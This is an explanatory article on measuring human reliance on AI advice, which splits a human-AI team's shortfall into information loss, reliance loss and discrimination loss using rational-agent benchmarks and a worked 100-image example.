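# Splitting the loss of human-AI teams into reliance loss and information loss

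## Why accuracy alone does not show what went wrong in a human-AI team

In AI-advised decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist forms an opinion of a scan, sees a model's reading and then signs a diagnosis. In much of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial can consult a computed risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the population lives in jurisdictions with such tools.

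People usually hope that a human-AI team will achieve complementary performance, meaning a better result than either the person or the AI would get alone. When a team falls short, its accuracy gives little indication of why. The available information may not have been enough for anyone to decide correctly. The person may also have followed the AI too often, too rarely, or at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to separate some of these causes. They compare people's decisions with those of a rational agent, a hypothetical decision-maker who knows how the AI's advice, the person's own judgment and the truth are statistically related.

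Liu and colleagues give two reasons to keep a person in the loop. Liability or accountability may require it, as with treatment decisions in medicine, or the person may have information that was missing from the model's training data. Where neither reason applies, they expect automation to do better, because decades of studies found that human judgment did worse on average than statistical prediction when both had the same information. Hopes for complementary performance depend mostly on the second reason.

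Even a randomised trial can fail to show why a result was disappointing. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, judges saw the defendant's risk score in randomly selected cases. According to Liu and colleagues, the score made almost no difference to decisions on average, though judges who saw it were more lenient towards women. The judges could have ignored the score, or it could have made them more lenient in some cases and more severe in others.

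### How well teams do on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. On average, teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.23. Results varied widely between experiments. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73% and the team got 69%. In an experiment of the same design with photographs of birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI got 73% and the team got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which may well be true but can't be tested using only the accuracies of the person, the AI and the team.

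Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) and found that only 10 gave participants the right answer after each decision. The gap between the team and its better partner was −0.17 without this feedback and +0.12 with it, and neither figure differs credibly from zero. Studies with AI explanations but no feedback had a clearly negative result, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but it rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Max Planck Neuroscience called the earlier verdict "overly pessimistic" in its announcement of 15 October 2026, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment,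 so something else about those ten could account for the difference.

Eleven days later, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported a much larger tally, restricted to generative AI. It used AI agents to search the literature and extract the results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (−0.35, from the 171 effect sizes that allow the comparison). Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the pipeline, so single entries deserve some caution. Still, the collection shows the same pattern as the 2024 one and barely overlaps with it. The shortfall therefore looks real for newer systems too, and the Max Planck reanalysis is best read as a clue to when it might shrink.

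### The usual definition of appropriate reliance

To explain the shortfall, researchers mostly look at reliance. In the typical experiment, a participant judges a case, sees the AI's recommendation and then keeps or changes their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure whether reliance is appropriate, and 20 of them used this sequence.

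Reliance is usually defined as appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies applied this definition to every case. Another ten used a narrower version that excludes cases where the person's first answer already matched the AI's. The narrower version is better because, if the person and the AI independently make the same mistake and the person sticks to it, the broad version counts this as over-reliance, even though the person might have given the same answer without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason for excluding such cases, which is that reliance cannot be inferred from them. However, both versions can be applied only when the correct answer is known.

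Work from late 2026 still scores reliance this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, and acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. The caution is warranted because, when advice is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of it, whether or not it is correct, tends to raise this kind of score.

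Guo and colleagues found a worse problem, which is that the same people can appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much. When a team beats the person alone but scores below the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little, because accepting every recommendation would have matched the AI's score. Yet in several experiments with such teams (Guo and colleagues cite work on clinical decision support, antidepressant selection and fake hotel reviews), most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the definition above.

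Guo and colleagues attribute the trouble to two separate problems that the definition combines. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right overall, or may know the overall rate but fail to tell, from the information visible in a particular case, whether to follow the advice. These problems need different remedies, and a count of the AI mistakes that people accepted does not show which remedy a team needs. For the first, a designer could show people the AI's accuracy on past cases. The second may call for better explanations, stronger incentives, or an interface that makes people think before they accept the advice.

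### Judging by hindsight

Judging a decision by its outcome can also be unfair. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, ask whether it was "inappropriate" to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome happened to be bad. They also describe two loan applications that are identical in every recorded respect and get the same recommendation from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the loan officer should have followed the AI in one case and overruled it in the other, even though the officer had no way to tell them apart.

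Over many cases, luck averages out of the team's total score but not out of the labels given to individual decisions. Someone who follows advice that is right 85% of the time will be marked as over-relying in the other 15% of those cases, however long the experiment runs, and could avoid those marks only by knowing the answers beforehand.

Fok and Weld call the usual notion of appropriate reliance outcome-graded. They prefer a strategy-graded notion, in which following the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person. Suppose a person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI, they have acted sensibly even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

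Teams with equally good outcome-graded reliance can also get very different results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes and get 80% and 50% right alone. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them recognise when it is right. They accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves. Their reliance is nearly flawless by the usual definition, yet Avery can expect to score 82% and Blake 55%.

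The usual definition also ignores the size of a mistake. Overruling an AI that was only slightly more likely to be right than oneself reduces the payoff very little on average, but the definition counts it the same as overruling one that was far more likely to be right, which reduces the payoff a lot. Guo and colleagues therefore measure mistakes by the payoff lost.

Strategy-graded reliance leaves open what information the expectation should rest on. Fok and Weld list several candidates, including the AI's past record, the features of the case and the recommendation itself (an AI that rarely raises false alarms deserves more trust when it does raise an alarm). The choice matters because a person who goes only by past records will always side with the same member of the team, so the team can never beat its better member. To say what could have been expected in a given case, one has to specify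 what information was available and how it relates to the truth.

### The parts of a decision problem

Statistical decision theory has a few terms for describing what went wrong in a human-AI team. Guo and colleagues illustrate them with an imagined experiment in which 200 people each read the profiles of 20 defendants and predict whether each defendant will be re-arrested.

The *outcome* is the fact the decision-maker does not yet know, here whether a re-arrest follows. The *action* is what the decision-maker chooses, here a prediction of yes or no. A *signal* is anything observed before the choice that may carry information about the outcome. The profile and the AI's recommendation are both signals. The decision-maker's own first judgment is one too, because it is also evidence about the case.

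A *scoring rule* sets the payoff for each combination of action and outcome. In the imagined experiment, a correct final prediction earns 50 cents and a wrong one earns nothing. When people report a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers prefer a *proper* scoring rule, which maximises people's expected payoff when they report the probability they actually believe.

The *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of signals and outcome: how often the AI predicts re-arrest, the person predicts none and a re-arrest follows, and so on through all the combinations. It contains everything anyone could learn about how far to trust each signal. *Bayes' rule* turns it into a probability for the case at hand:

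P(outcome | signal) = P(outcome and signal) / P(signal)

For each case, a rational agent works out how often the outcome occurs among all cases with the same signal, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The average payoff this earns is the rational benchmark, the highest average that anyone limited to the same signals and actions can achieve.

### An example with 100 cases

In this made-up example, a person and an AI each judge whether a condition is present or absent in 100 images. The two outcomes are equally likely. Errors are symmetric, so "present" and "absent" answers from the same source are equally trustworthy. A correct final decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none. Half the images are clear and half are blurred, and anyone can see which is which. The counts represent known probabilities, so there is no sampling error.

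| Kind of case | Cases | AI right | Person right | Final decision follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, clear image | 30 | 27 | 27 | same answer |
| Agree, blurred image | 30 | 27 | 27 | same answer |
| Disagree, clear image | 20 | 17 | 3 | 15 |
| Disagree, blurred image | 20 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 70 | 28 of 40 disagreements |

There are only two possible answers, so when the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. The AI is right in 24 of the 40 disagreements, or 60%, but this rate depends on how clear the image is. The AI is right in 17 of the 20 disagreements over clear images (85%) but only 7 of the 20 over blurred images (35%), where the person is more likely to be right.

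In the final decisions, the person keeps every answer on which the two agreed. Where they disagreed, the person follows the AI in 15 of the clear cases and 13 of the blurred ones, picked at random within each kind. The expected score is then:

- agreed cases: 27 + 27 = 54
- clear disagreements: 15 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.15 = 13.5
- blurred disagreements: 13 × 0.35 + 7 × 0.65 = 9.1

The total is 76.6, better than the person's 70 and short of the AI's 78.

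The contradiction that Guo and colleagues describe also appears here. The team scores below the AI, which suggests that the person relies on the AI too little. But of the expected errors in the 40 disagreements, 10.7 come from accepting wrong advice and 6.7 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that the person relies on it too much. The broad version of the definition would add the six shared mistakes to the 10.7, for a total of 16.7.

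The score of 76.6 also does not identify the behaviour that produced it. The person described above followed the AI in 28 of the 40 disagreements. Someone who followed it in 12 clear and 6 blurred disagreements, 18 in total, would have the same expected score, as would someone who followed it in 18 clear and all 20 blurred disagreements, 38 in total.

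## The best score the available signals allow

Whether 76.6 is a poor score depends on how well the person in the example could have done. In each case they had three signals: their own first judgment, the AI's answer, and whether the image was clear or blurred. Guo and colleagues compare the team with a rational agent, both when the agent knows nothing about the individual case and when it sees all the signals.

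### The baseline, the benchmark and the gap between them

Without signals, the agent knows only how well the AI and the person do overall, and can only pick one of them and follow it throughout. The *rational baseline* is therefore the better of the two scores that the AI and the person get alone:

baseline = max( E[S(AI's answer, outcome)], E[S(person's answer, outcome)] )

Here S is the scoring rule and E is the expected value over the joint distribution. A team has to score above the baseline to achieve complementary performance.

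With signals, the agent can choose afresh in every case. When the only choice is whom to follow, the *rational benchmark* is the better of the two expected payoffs for each combination of signals, v, weighted by how often that combination occurs:

benchmark = Σ P(v) × max( E[S(AI's answer, outcome) | v], E[S(person's answer, outcome) | v] )

The benchmark minus the baseline is the *value of combination*, which Guo and colleagues call the value of rational complementation. It is the most a team can expect to gain over its better member.

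| Kind of case | Cases | Right if one follows the AI | Right if one follows the person | Rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 60 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Disagree, clear image | 20 | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| Disagree, blurred image | 20 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 70 | 84 |

When the person and the AI disagree in the example, the agent follows the AI on clear images and the person on blurred ones. The baseline is 78 and the benchmark is 84, so the value of combination is 6. The team scored 76.6, which is 7.4 points below the benchmark.

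Guo and colleagues also use the value of combination as a unit, with the baseline at 0 and the benchmark at 1. On this scale, a score of 81 would be 0.5, and the team's 76.6 is about −0.23. The unit helps when comparing designs. If a new kind of explanation raised the score by three points, that would be half of the possible gain in this task, but only a tenth in a task where the value of combination was 30.

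All six points depend on seeing whether the image is clear. An agent who saw only the two answers would know that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, would follow it in all 40, and would score 78, the same as the baseline. So even when the person and the AI make different mistakes, the team can beat the baseline only if something indicates which of them to follow in a given case.

As Liu and colleagues note, the comparison requires independent decisions by the person and the AI on a representative set of cases. It doesn't require decisions made with the AI's help, so a researcher can find out whether a task leaves room for complementary performance before running the main experiment. With scans or free text, hardly any combination of signals occurs twice, so researchers have to estimate the benchmark. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments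 Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend doing this kind of analysis before an experiment. They also found that researchers seldom compare their participants with the best attainable score, even when they have designed the payoffs carefully.

### Why nobody can expect to beat the benchmark

In the 20 disagreements over blurred images, the signals give no way to tell the cases apart, so the expected score depends only on how many times the person follows the AI. If they follow it k times, they can expect 0.35k + 0.65(20 − k) correct answers, which equals 13 − 0.3k and is highest when k is zero. The person in the example followed the AI 13 times, so their expected score was 3.9 correct answers below this maximum.

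No decision-maker can have a higher expected payoff than a rational agent with the same signals. For any given signals, a decision-maker's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the available actions, weighted by the probability of taking each one. That average can't be higher than the expected payoff of the best action, which the rational agent always chooses. Since this is true for every combination of signals, it is also true of the overall expected payoff.

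The argument assumes nothing about how people think, so it holds whether they reason carefully, go by a hunch or toss a coin. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026) make the same point about the value of a signal, which limits what anyone can gain from it under any decision rule. They add that this value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal. The benchmark is never below the baseline for the same reason. Real people may still do worse after seeing a signal.

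The ceiling applies to expected scores, so a lucky person can still exceed it on a particular set of images. It also applies only to people who have no information beyond the listed signals. A doctor who notices that a patient looks unwell may beat a benchmark computed from the scan alone. Guo and colleagues give their agent the features of the case, the AI's recommendation and the person's first judgment. They leave out the AI's explanations, reasoning that an explanation derived from the features and the recommendation gives a rational agent no new information about the outcome.

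An agent who knows how every feature of a case relates to the outcome sets a very demanding standard. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers an easier standard for systems that show people a set of plausible answers instead of a single recommendation. Its agent knows how the sets relate to the truth but doesn't see the features of the case. This standard may be closer to what people can achieve, but someone who uses the features well could exceed it.

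The benchmark also treats the signals as fixed, but advice can change what information people gather. In an example from *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a patient can be in one of three states, and a rational decision-maker without AI pays for diagnostic information before choosing a treatment. With the AI's advice, she stops gathering information, whatever the advice is. Her payoff before costs falls by about 17.6%, but her payoff after costs rises because she no longer pays for the information. A benchmark that included her unaided judgment would therefore include knowledge she no longer has. Experiments that collect a first judgment before showing the advice largely avoid this problem, but it may remain in a busy clinic.

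Even with the right signals, few people could be expected to reach the benchmark. They would need to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and when each tends to be right. Amin and colleagues think people are far from knowing this in such detail in most real settings. Experiments often don't supply this information either. Hullman and colleagues looked at 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and found that only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. The distance to the benchmark therefore measures how much there was to gain, but doesn't by itself show that people reasoned badly.

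### Information loss

In the example, someone who knew the truth in every case would score 100, which is 16 points more than the benchmark. This gap is the *information loss*. It consists of the 6 cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, the 3 disagreements over clear images in which the person is right, and the 7 disagreements over blurred images in which the AI is right.

Closer attention would not recover these points, because the signals are the same in the 7 blurred cases where the AI is right as in the 13 where it is wrong. Following the AI in all 20 would gain 7 correct answers and lose 13, and following it in a random few would, on average, gain and lose answers in the same proportion. Overruling the shared answers would be worse, since it would correct 6 mistakes and introduce 54.

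A new signal can reduce the information loss. Suppose the AI also displayed a confidence level, which was high in 8 of the 20 blurred disagreements and low in the other 12. The AI is right in 6 of the high-confidence cases and 1 of the low-confidence cases. The agent would follow the AI when its confidence was high and the person when it was low, and get 6 + 11 = 17 cases right instead of 13. The benchmark would rise to 88 and the information loss would fall to 12. If the confidence level had instead divided the cases into two groups of 10, with the AI right 4 times in one and 3 times in the other, the agent would have followed the person in both groups and the benchmark would have stayed at 84.

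A second scan, a blood test or a different AI model could also serve as a new signal. Training the person to make better use of the two existing answers wouldn't add a signal, though it might well recover some of the 7.4 points below the benchmark. We can't tell from the size of the information loss how much of it anyone could remove. Some of the 16 cases might be easy to settle with a test that nobody has ordered, and others might be unpredictable with any existing test.

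### Choosing an adviser or choosing any action

The agent in the 2024 framework may only adopt one of the two answers on offer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use an agent who may take any action, a, that the decision problem allows:

unrestricted benchmark = Σ P(v) × max over a of E[S(a, outcome) | v]

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) already defined the benchmark this way. The baseline also changes. Without signals, the unrestricted agent has no one to follow, so it must take the same action every time. In the example, it answers "present" for all 100 images and gets 50 right. The unrestricted benchmark is still 84, but the gain from the signals is now 34 points instead of 6. Anyone comparing figures from the two frameworks should check which baseline each figure uses.

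With only two possible answers, the two benchmarks can differ only when both advisers give the same answer and it is probably wrong. If the advisers disagree, their answers already include both options. In the example they agree on 60 images and are right about 90% of them, so there is no reason to overrule them.

An example from Amin and colleagues shows how two sensible advisers can both give advice that is probably wrong. A disease affects 100 people in 100,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and their errors are independent. The AI flags about 1,069 people, of whom 70 are sick, so a single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If treatment is worthwhile only above, say, 50%, neither the AI nor the doctor will recommend treating anyone. But they both flag about 59 of the same people, of whom 49 are sick, an 83.1% chance of disease. An agent who sees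 both flags and can act freely will treat these 59 people, while one who has to adopt the doctor's or the AI's recommendation will treat nobody. The agent needs to see the flags themselves, because two recommendations that are always "don't treat" carry no information.

The difference matters more when people report probabilities. Suppose that the outcome is as likely as not beforehand and that the person and the AI each put its probability at 0.7. Suppose also that the forecasts are conditionally independent, which means that for someone who knew the outcome, one forecast would give no clue to the other. The best combined forecast then follows from multiplying odds:

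combined odds = (odds from the person × odds from the AI) / prior odds

*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) gives the equivalent formula for probabilities. Two forecasts of 0.7 each correspond to odds of 7 to 3. With prior odds of 1, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. An agent who has to adopt one of the forecasts can only report 0.7, which has an expected squared error of 0.845 × 0.3² + 0.155 × 0.7², or about 0.152, compared with 0.131 for reporting 0.845.

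The prior matters as well. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024, with a different Guo as first author) gives a weather example. The prior chance of rain is 30%, and two forecasters with conditionally independent evidence both say 50%. Averaging gives 50%, but the right answer is 70%, because each forecaster has separate evidence that raised the chance from 30% to 50%. If both had relied on the same evidence, 50% would have been right.

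Someone who sees only the forecasts usually doesn't know the prior or how the forecasts are related. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out that the exact Bayesian forecast can't be computed without this information, although a fixed rule can still imitate the multiplication of odds. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* measures the added error when two forecasters have conditionally independent evidence about a yes-or-no outcome. The best rule found there has an expected squared error at most 0.0226 above that of an aggregator who knows everything, and no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than about 0.0225. For comparison, the step from 0.152 to 0.131 is a drop of 0.021.

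With probability forecasts, a person can do better than the restricted benchmark. Someone who saw the two forecasts of 0.7 and reported 0.8 could expect a squared error of about 0.133, which is lower than the benchmark's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way choice may not suit continuous answers, because people will often settle on a number that neither adviser gave. The restricted benchmark is still the natural choice for studying whom people follow, but information loss should be measured from the unrestricted benchmark. Otherwise it includes points that a freer use of the same signals could recover.

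### Where the approach comes from

The idea of judging information by what it lets people achieve goes back to mid-century statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, built on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He used "experiment" to mean any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. For each experiment, he considered every combination of expected losses that a statistician could attain by acting on the observation. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the statistician attain every combination that the other does. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

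Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, calls this a "somewhat agnostic approach" because it describes what a decision-maker could achieve without specifying what they would choose. The rational benchmark is narrower, since it is the best attainable result in one decision problem with a known joint distribution.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) turned this into a tool for experiments in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. They compare their method to ideal-observer analysis in the psychology of perception, which uses a Bayesian agent as an upper limit on human performance, and they add the baseline as a lower reference point. Guo and colleagues later kept these definitions but replaced the choice of an action with the choice of whom to follow.

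In one example, people see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't. The expected low is always 5 °C, but the uncertainty varies between four levels, and it freezes on about 8% of nights. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which scores −7.96 on average. An agent who can see the uncertainty salts only at the two highest levels and scores −5.69, so the forecast raises the best average score by 2.27 points.

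Wu and colleagues use "information loss" more narrowly, for the loss from using a chart instead of the most informative one in the study. By their definition, a chart that shows only the expected temperature has an information loss of 100%, because it looks the same every night, and the charts that show the uncertainty have none. In the sense used here, even the best of these charts has an information loss of 5.69 points, because someone who knew whether it would freeze would never lose points.

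The calculation also showed a weakness in the imagined experiment, which gave participants little financial reason to read the chart. With a fixed payment of one dollar per decision plus one cent per point, a participant who ignored the chart and never salted could expect 92.0 cents. Reading the chart perfectly would raise that to only 94.3 cents.

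## Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

The person in the example scored 76.6, 7.4 points below the rational benchmark. Guo and colleagues split a gap like this into the points a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and the points they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

A short formula makes the arithmetic easier. Someone who never follows the AI scores 70. Each time they follow it in a disagreement, they gain 0.7 points on average if the image is clear (0.85 − 0.15) and lose 0.3 if it is blurred. If the person follows the AI in c clear and b blurred disagreements, then:

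expected score = 70 + 0.7c − 0.3b

With 15 clear and 13 blurred disagreements, this gives the person's 76.6.

### The reliance level

Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's first judgment:

reliance level = P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first judgment)

The reliance level counts only cases where the person and the AI disagree, as in the narrower version of the usual definition. In the example, the person followed the AI in 28 of 40 disagreements, so the reliance level is 70%.

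The *appropriate reliance level* is the rational agent's level. Here it is 50%, because the rational agent follows the AI in all 20 clear disagreements and in none of the blurred ones. Someone above this level over-relies on the AI, and someone below it under-relies. Under these definitions, over-reliance describes someone's behaviour over many cases, so a single decision can't be an instance of it.

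The appropriate level is the share of disagreements in which the AI is more likely than the human to be right. It differs from the AI's accuracy (78%) and from the share of disagreements in which the AI is actually right (60%). If the AI had been right in 55% of the blurred disagreements instead of 35%, the appropriate level would have been 100%, even though the AI would still have been wrong in 12 of the 40 disagreements.

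### A rational agent with a quota

To separate the two kinds of loss, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational agent who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did but is free to choose the cases. The agent's expected score is the *constrained benchmark*, which they call the mis-reliant rational benchmark. The agent chooses as follows:

1. For each disagreement, it works out the AI's expected advantage, which is the expected payoff of the AI's answer minus that of the person's answer, given the signals.
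2. It ranks the disagreements from the largest advantage to the smallest.
3. It follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota is used up, and keeps the person's answer in the rest.

No other choice of cases gives a higher expected score at the same rate of following the AI. If the agent followed the AI in one case but not in another where the AI's advantage was larger, swapping the two would raise the expected score without changing the rate.

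In the example, the quota is 28. The 20 clear disagreements come first, with an advantage of 0.7 each, and the blurred ones follow, at −0.3 each. To meet the quota, the agent has to follow the AI on all 20 clear images and any 8 of the blurred ones, since nothing distinguishes the blurred images from each other. The constrained benchmark is 70 + 14 − 2.4 = 81.6.

When Guo and colleagues analyse an experiment, they give each participant a separate quota, which can change the result a lot. Suppose one participant always follows the AI and scores 78, while another never follows it and scores 70. Their average reliance level is 50%, which is the appropriate level, and their average score of 74 is 10 points below the benchmark. With a joint quota, all 10 points would be attributed to following the AI in the wrong cases. With separate quotas, all 10 are attributed to how often each participant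 followed it, which seems right because neither was choosing between cases.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

The constrained benchmark divides the gap between the rational benchmark and the person's score:

reliance loss = rational benchmark − constrained benchmark

discrimination loss = constrained benchmark − person's score

Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the value of combination, which is 6 points in the example. The reliance loss is 84 − 81.6 = 2.4 points, or 40%. It comes from the 8 blurred images on which the agent has to follow the AI to meet the quota. The discrimination loss is 81.6 − 76.6 = 5.0 points, or 83%. The person followed the AI on five fewer clear images and five more blurred ones than the agent did. This loses 0.7 points on each clear image and 0.3 on each blurred one, or 1 point per pair.

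The two shares add up to 123% because the team scored 1.4 points below the baseline, so its total loss is larger than the value of combination. The shares would add up to 100% for a team exactly at the baseline, and to less for a team with complementary performance.

These percentages are hard to interpret when a task offers little to gain. If the benchmark were only half a point above the baseline, a reliance loss of 2.4 points would be 480%, and if the signals added nothing to the baseline, the percentage would be undefined. For this reason, it helps to report the losses in points as well.

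The split can tell apart people whose scores are identical. Two other ways of behaving that came up earlier would also score 76.6:

| AI followed on clear images | AI followed on blurred images | Reliance level | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 45% | 82.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 70% | 81.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 95% | 78.6 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

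The person at 45% follows the AI about as often as they should, and most of the points they lose come from choosing the wrong cases to follow it in. The person at 95% loses points mostly because they follow the AI nearly every time.

Payoff is also a better measure here than distance from the appropriate reliance level. In an extreme case that Guo and colleagues describe, neither the AI nor the person has any information about the outcome. Every reliance level then gets an equally poor score, so distance from the "right" one makes no difference. In the example, the direction of the error matters too. Even with a perfect choice of cases, following the AI 20 percentage points too often lowers the score by 2.4 points, while following it 20 percentage points too rarely lowers it by 5.6.

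### Whether following the AI less often would help

Following the AI less often would lower the score of the person in the example if the mix of clear and blurred images on which they follow it stayed the same. At the appropriate reliance of 50%, they would follow the AI on about 10.7 clear images and 9.3 blurred ones, and their score would fall from 76.6 to about 74.7. Always following the AI would give 78.

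| Change in behaviour | Clear | Blurred | Reliance level | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 13 | 70% | 76.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Follow less often, same mix | 10.7 | 9.3 | 50% | 74.7 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Follow less often, on blurred images only | 15 | 5 | 50% | 79.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Always follow | 20 | 20 | 100% | 78.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The person loses 0.7 points each time they stop following the AI on a clear image and gains 0.3 each time they stop on a blurred one. Following the AI less often therefore raises their score only if more than 70% of the cases they drop are blurred, and only 46% of the cases in which they currently follow it are blurred. If they dropped eight blurred images and no clear ones, they would gain 2.4 points, which is the whole reliance loss. So the reliance loss is what they could gain by correcting how often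 they follow the AI, provided they changed the right cases.

The appropriate level of 50% is thus the right target only for someone who picks the cases perfectly. Someone who can't tell at all when to follow the AI, and does so in a random share r of disagreements, can expect 70 + 8r points. This is highest when r is 1, so they should always follow the AI. The person in the example picks cases only a little better than at random. At their reliance level of 70%, random choice would score 75.6 points and perfect choice 81.6, and their own choice gains only one of those six points.

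*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), which dates from 1989 but was posted online later, made the same argument about the expert systems of the time. In its example, a computer aid is right 70% of the time and its user 60%. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, regardless of whether it is right. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem and gets only 40% right. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, lower than either alone. A user who cannot tell when the aid is wrong would do better to routinely accept its advice or routinely ignore it.

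Some ability to tell right advice from wrong may not change this. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is still below the 70% from accepting everything. But a user who accepts 90% of the right advice and only 10% of the wrong advice reaches 68% even with a worse aid that is right 55% of the time, compared with the 60% the user would get alone.

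Real teams can be in a similar position. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* and found that when people and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell the difference, but on these averages they would have done better by always following the AI, because it was right in roughly 62% of disagreements and they would have been right in only about 52%.

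This also resolves the contradiction in the hindsight definition of reliance. The person in the example follows the AI too often compared with someone who picks cases perfectly, but would gain by following it more given how they actually pick cases. Counting mistakes in hindsight doesn't specify which comparison a researcher means. In the 40 disagreements, the rational agent accepts wrong advice 3 times and rejects right advice 7 times, so by that count even this agent, the best possible decision-maker, looks prone to under-reliance.

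### Training people to trust the AI more or less

In the example, a warning to trust the AI less would probably lower the score unless it also helped the person see which advice to doubt. Telling them how accurate the AI is overall could raise the score by persuading them to follow its advice every time, but only to 78, the AI's score on its own. Teaching them that the AI does poorly on blurred images could raise the score to 84 and eliminate both losses, if they applied the lesson consistently.

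Guo and colleagues concede that steps to reduce one loss will likely affect the other, but they still think the split is useful when one loss is much larger, because it suggests where to begin. That seems fair, as long as readers don't treat the reliance loss as a forecast of what a change in trust would achieve. In the example, moving to the appropriate level of reliance with the same mix removes the 2.4 points of reliance loss but adds about 4.3 points of discrimination loss.

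Discrimination loss can also fall without people getting better at judging when to follow the AI. If the person started to follow the AI every time, their discrimination loss would drop from 5.0 to zero because they would no longer be choosing which cases to follow it on, though they would have learned nothing about the images. To see whether an intervention has improved people's judgment, a researcher could compare their score with that of someone who follows the AI equally often but in randomly chosen cases.

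*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested an intervention that mostly changed how often people followed the AI. Participants judged used-car prices with an AI that drew on photographs and specifications, and some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. Seeing this raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The AI was more accurate than the average participant. According to the paper, the same shift could do harm if people were more accurate than the AI.

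Lehner and colleagues suggested several ways to improve discernment itself. Users could learn roughly how the aid works, or the aid could flag cases where its advice deserves less weight, such as when a lot of data is missing. Users could also learn about the biases that make people overconfident in their own judgment. The last suggestion matters because, as Guo and colleagues point out, discrimination loss can arise from misjudging when either the AI or oneself is likely to be right. Their split doesn't separate these two causes, so a designer who finds a large discrimination loss still has to investigate where it comes from.

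### Other definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers still have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Several of the alternative measures give quite different results on the example.

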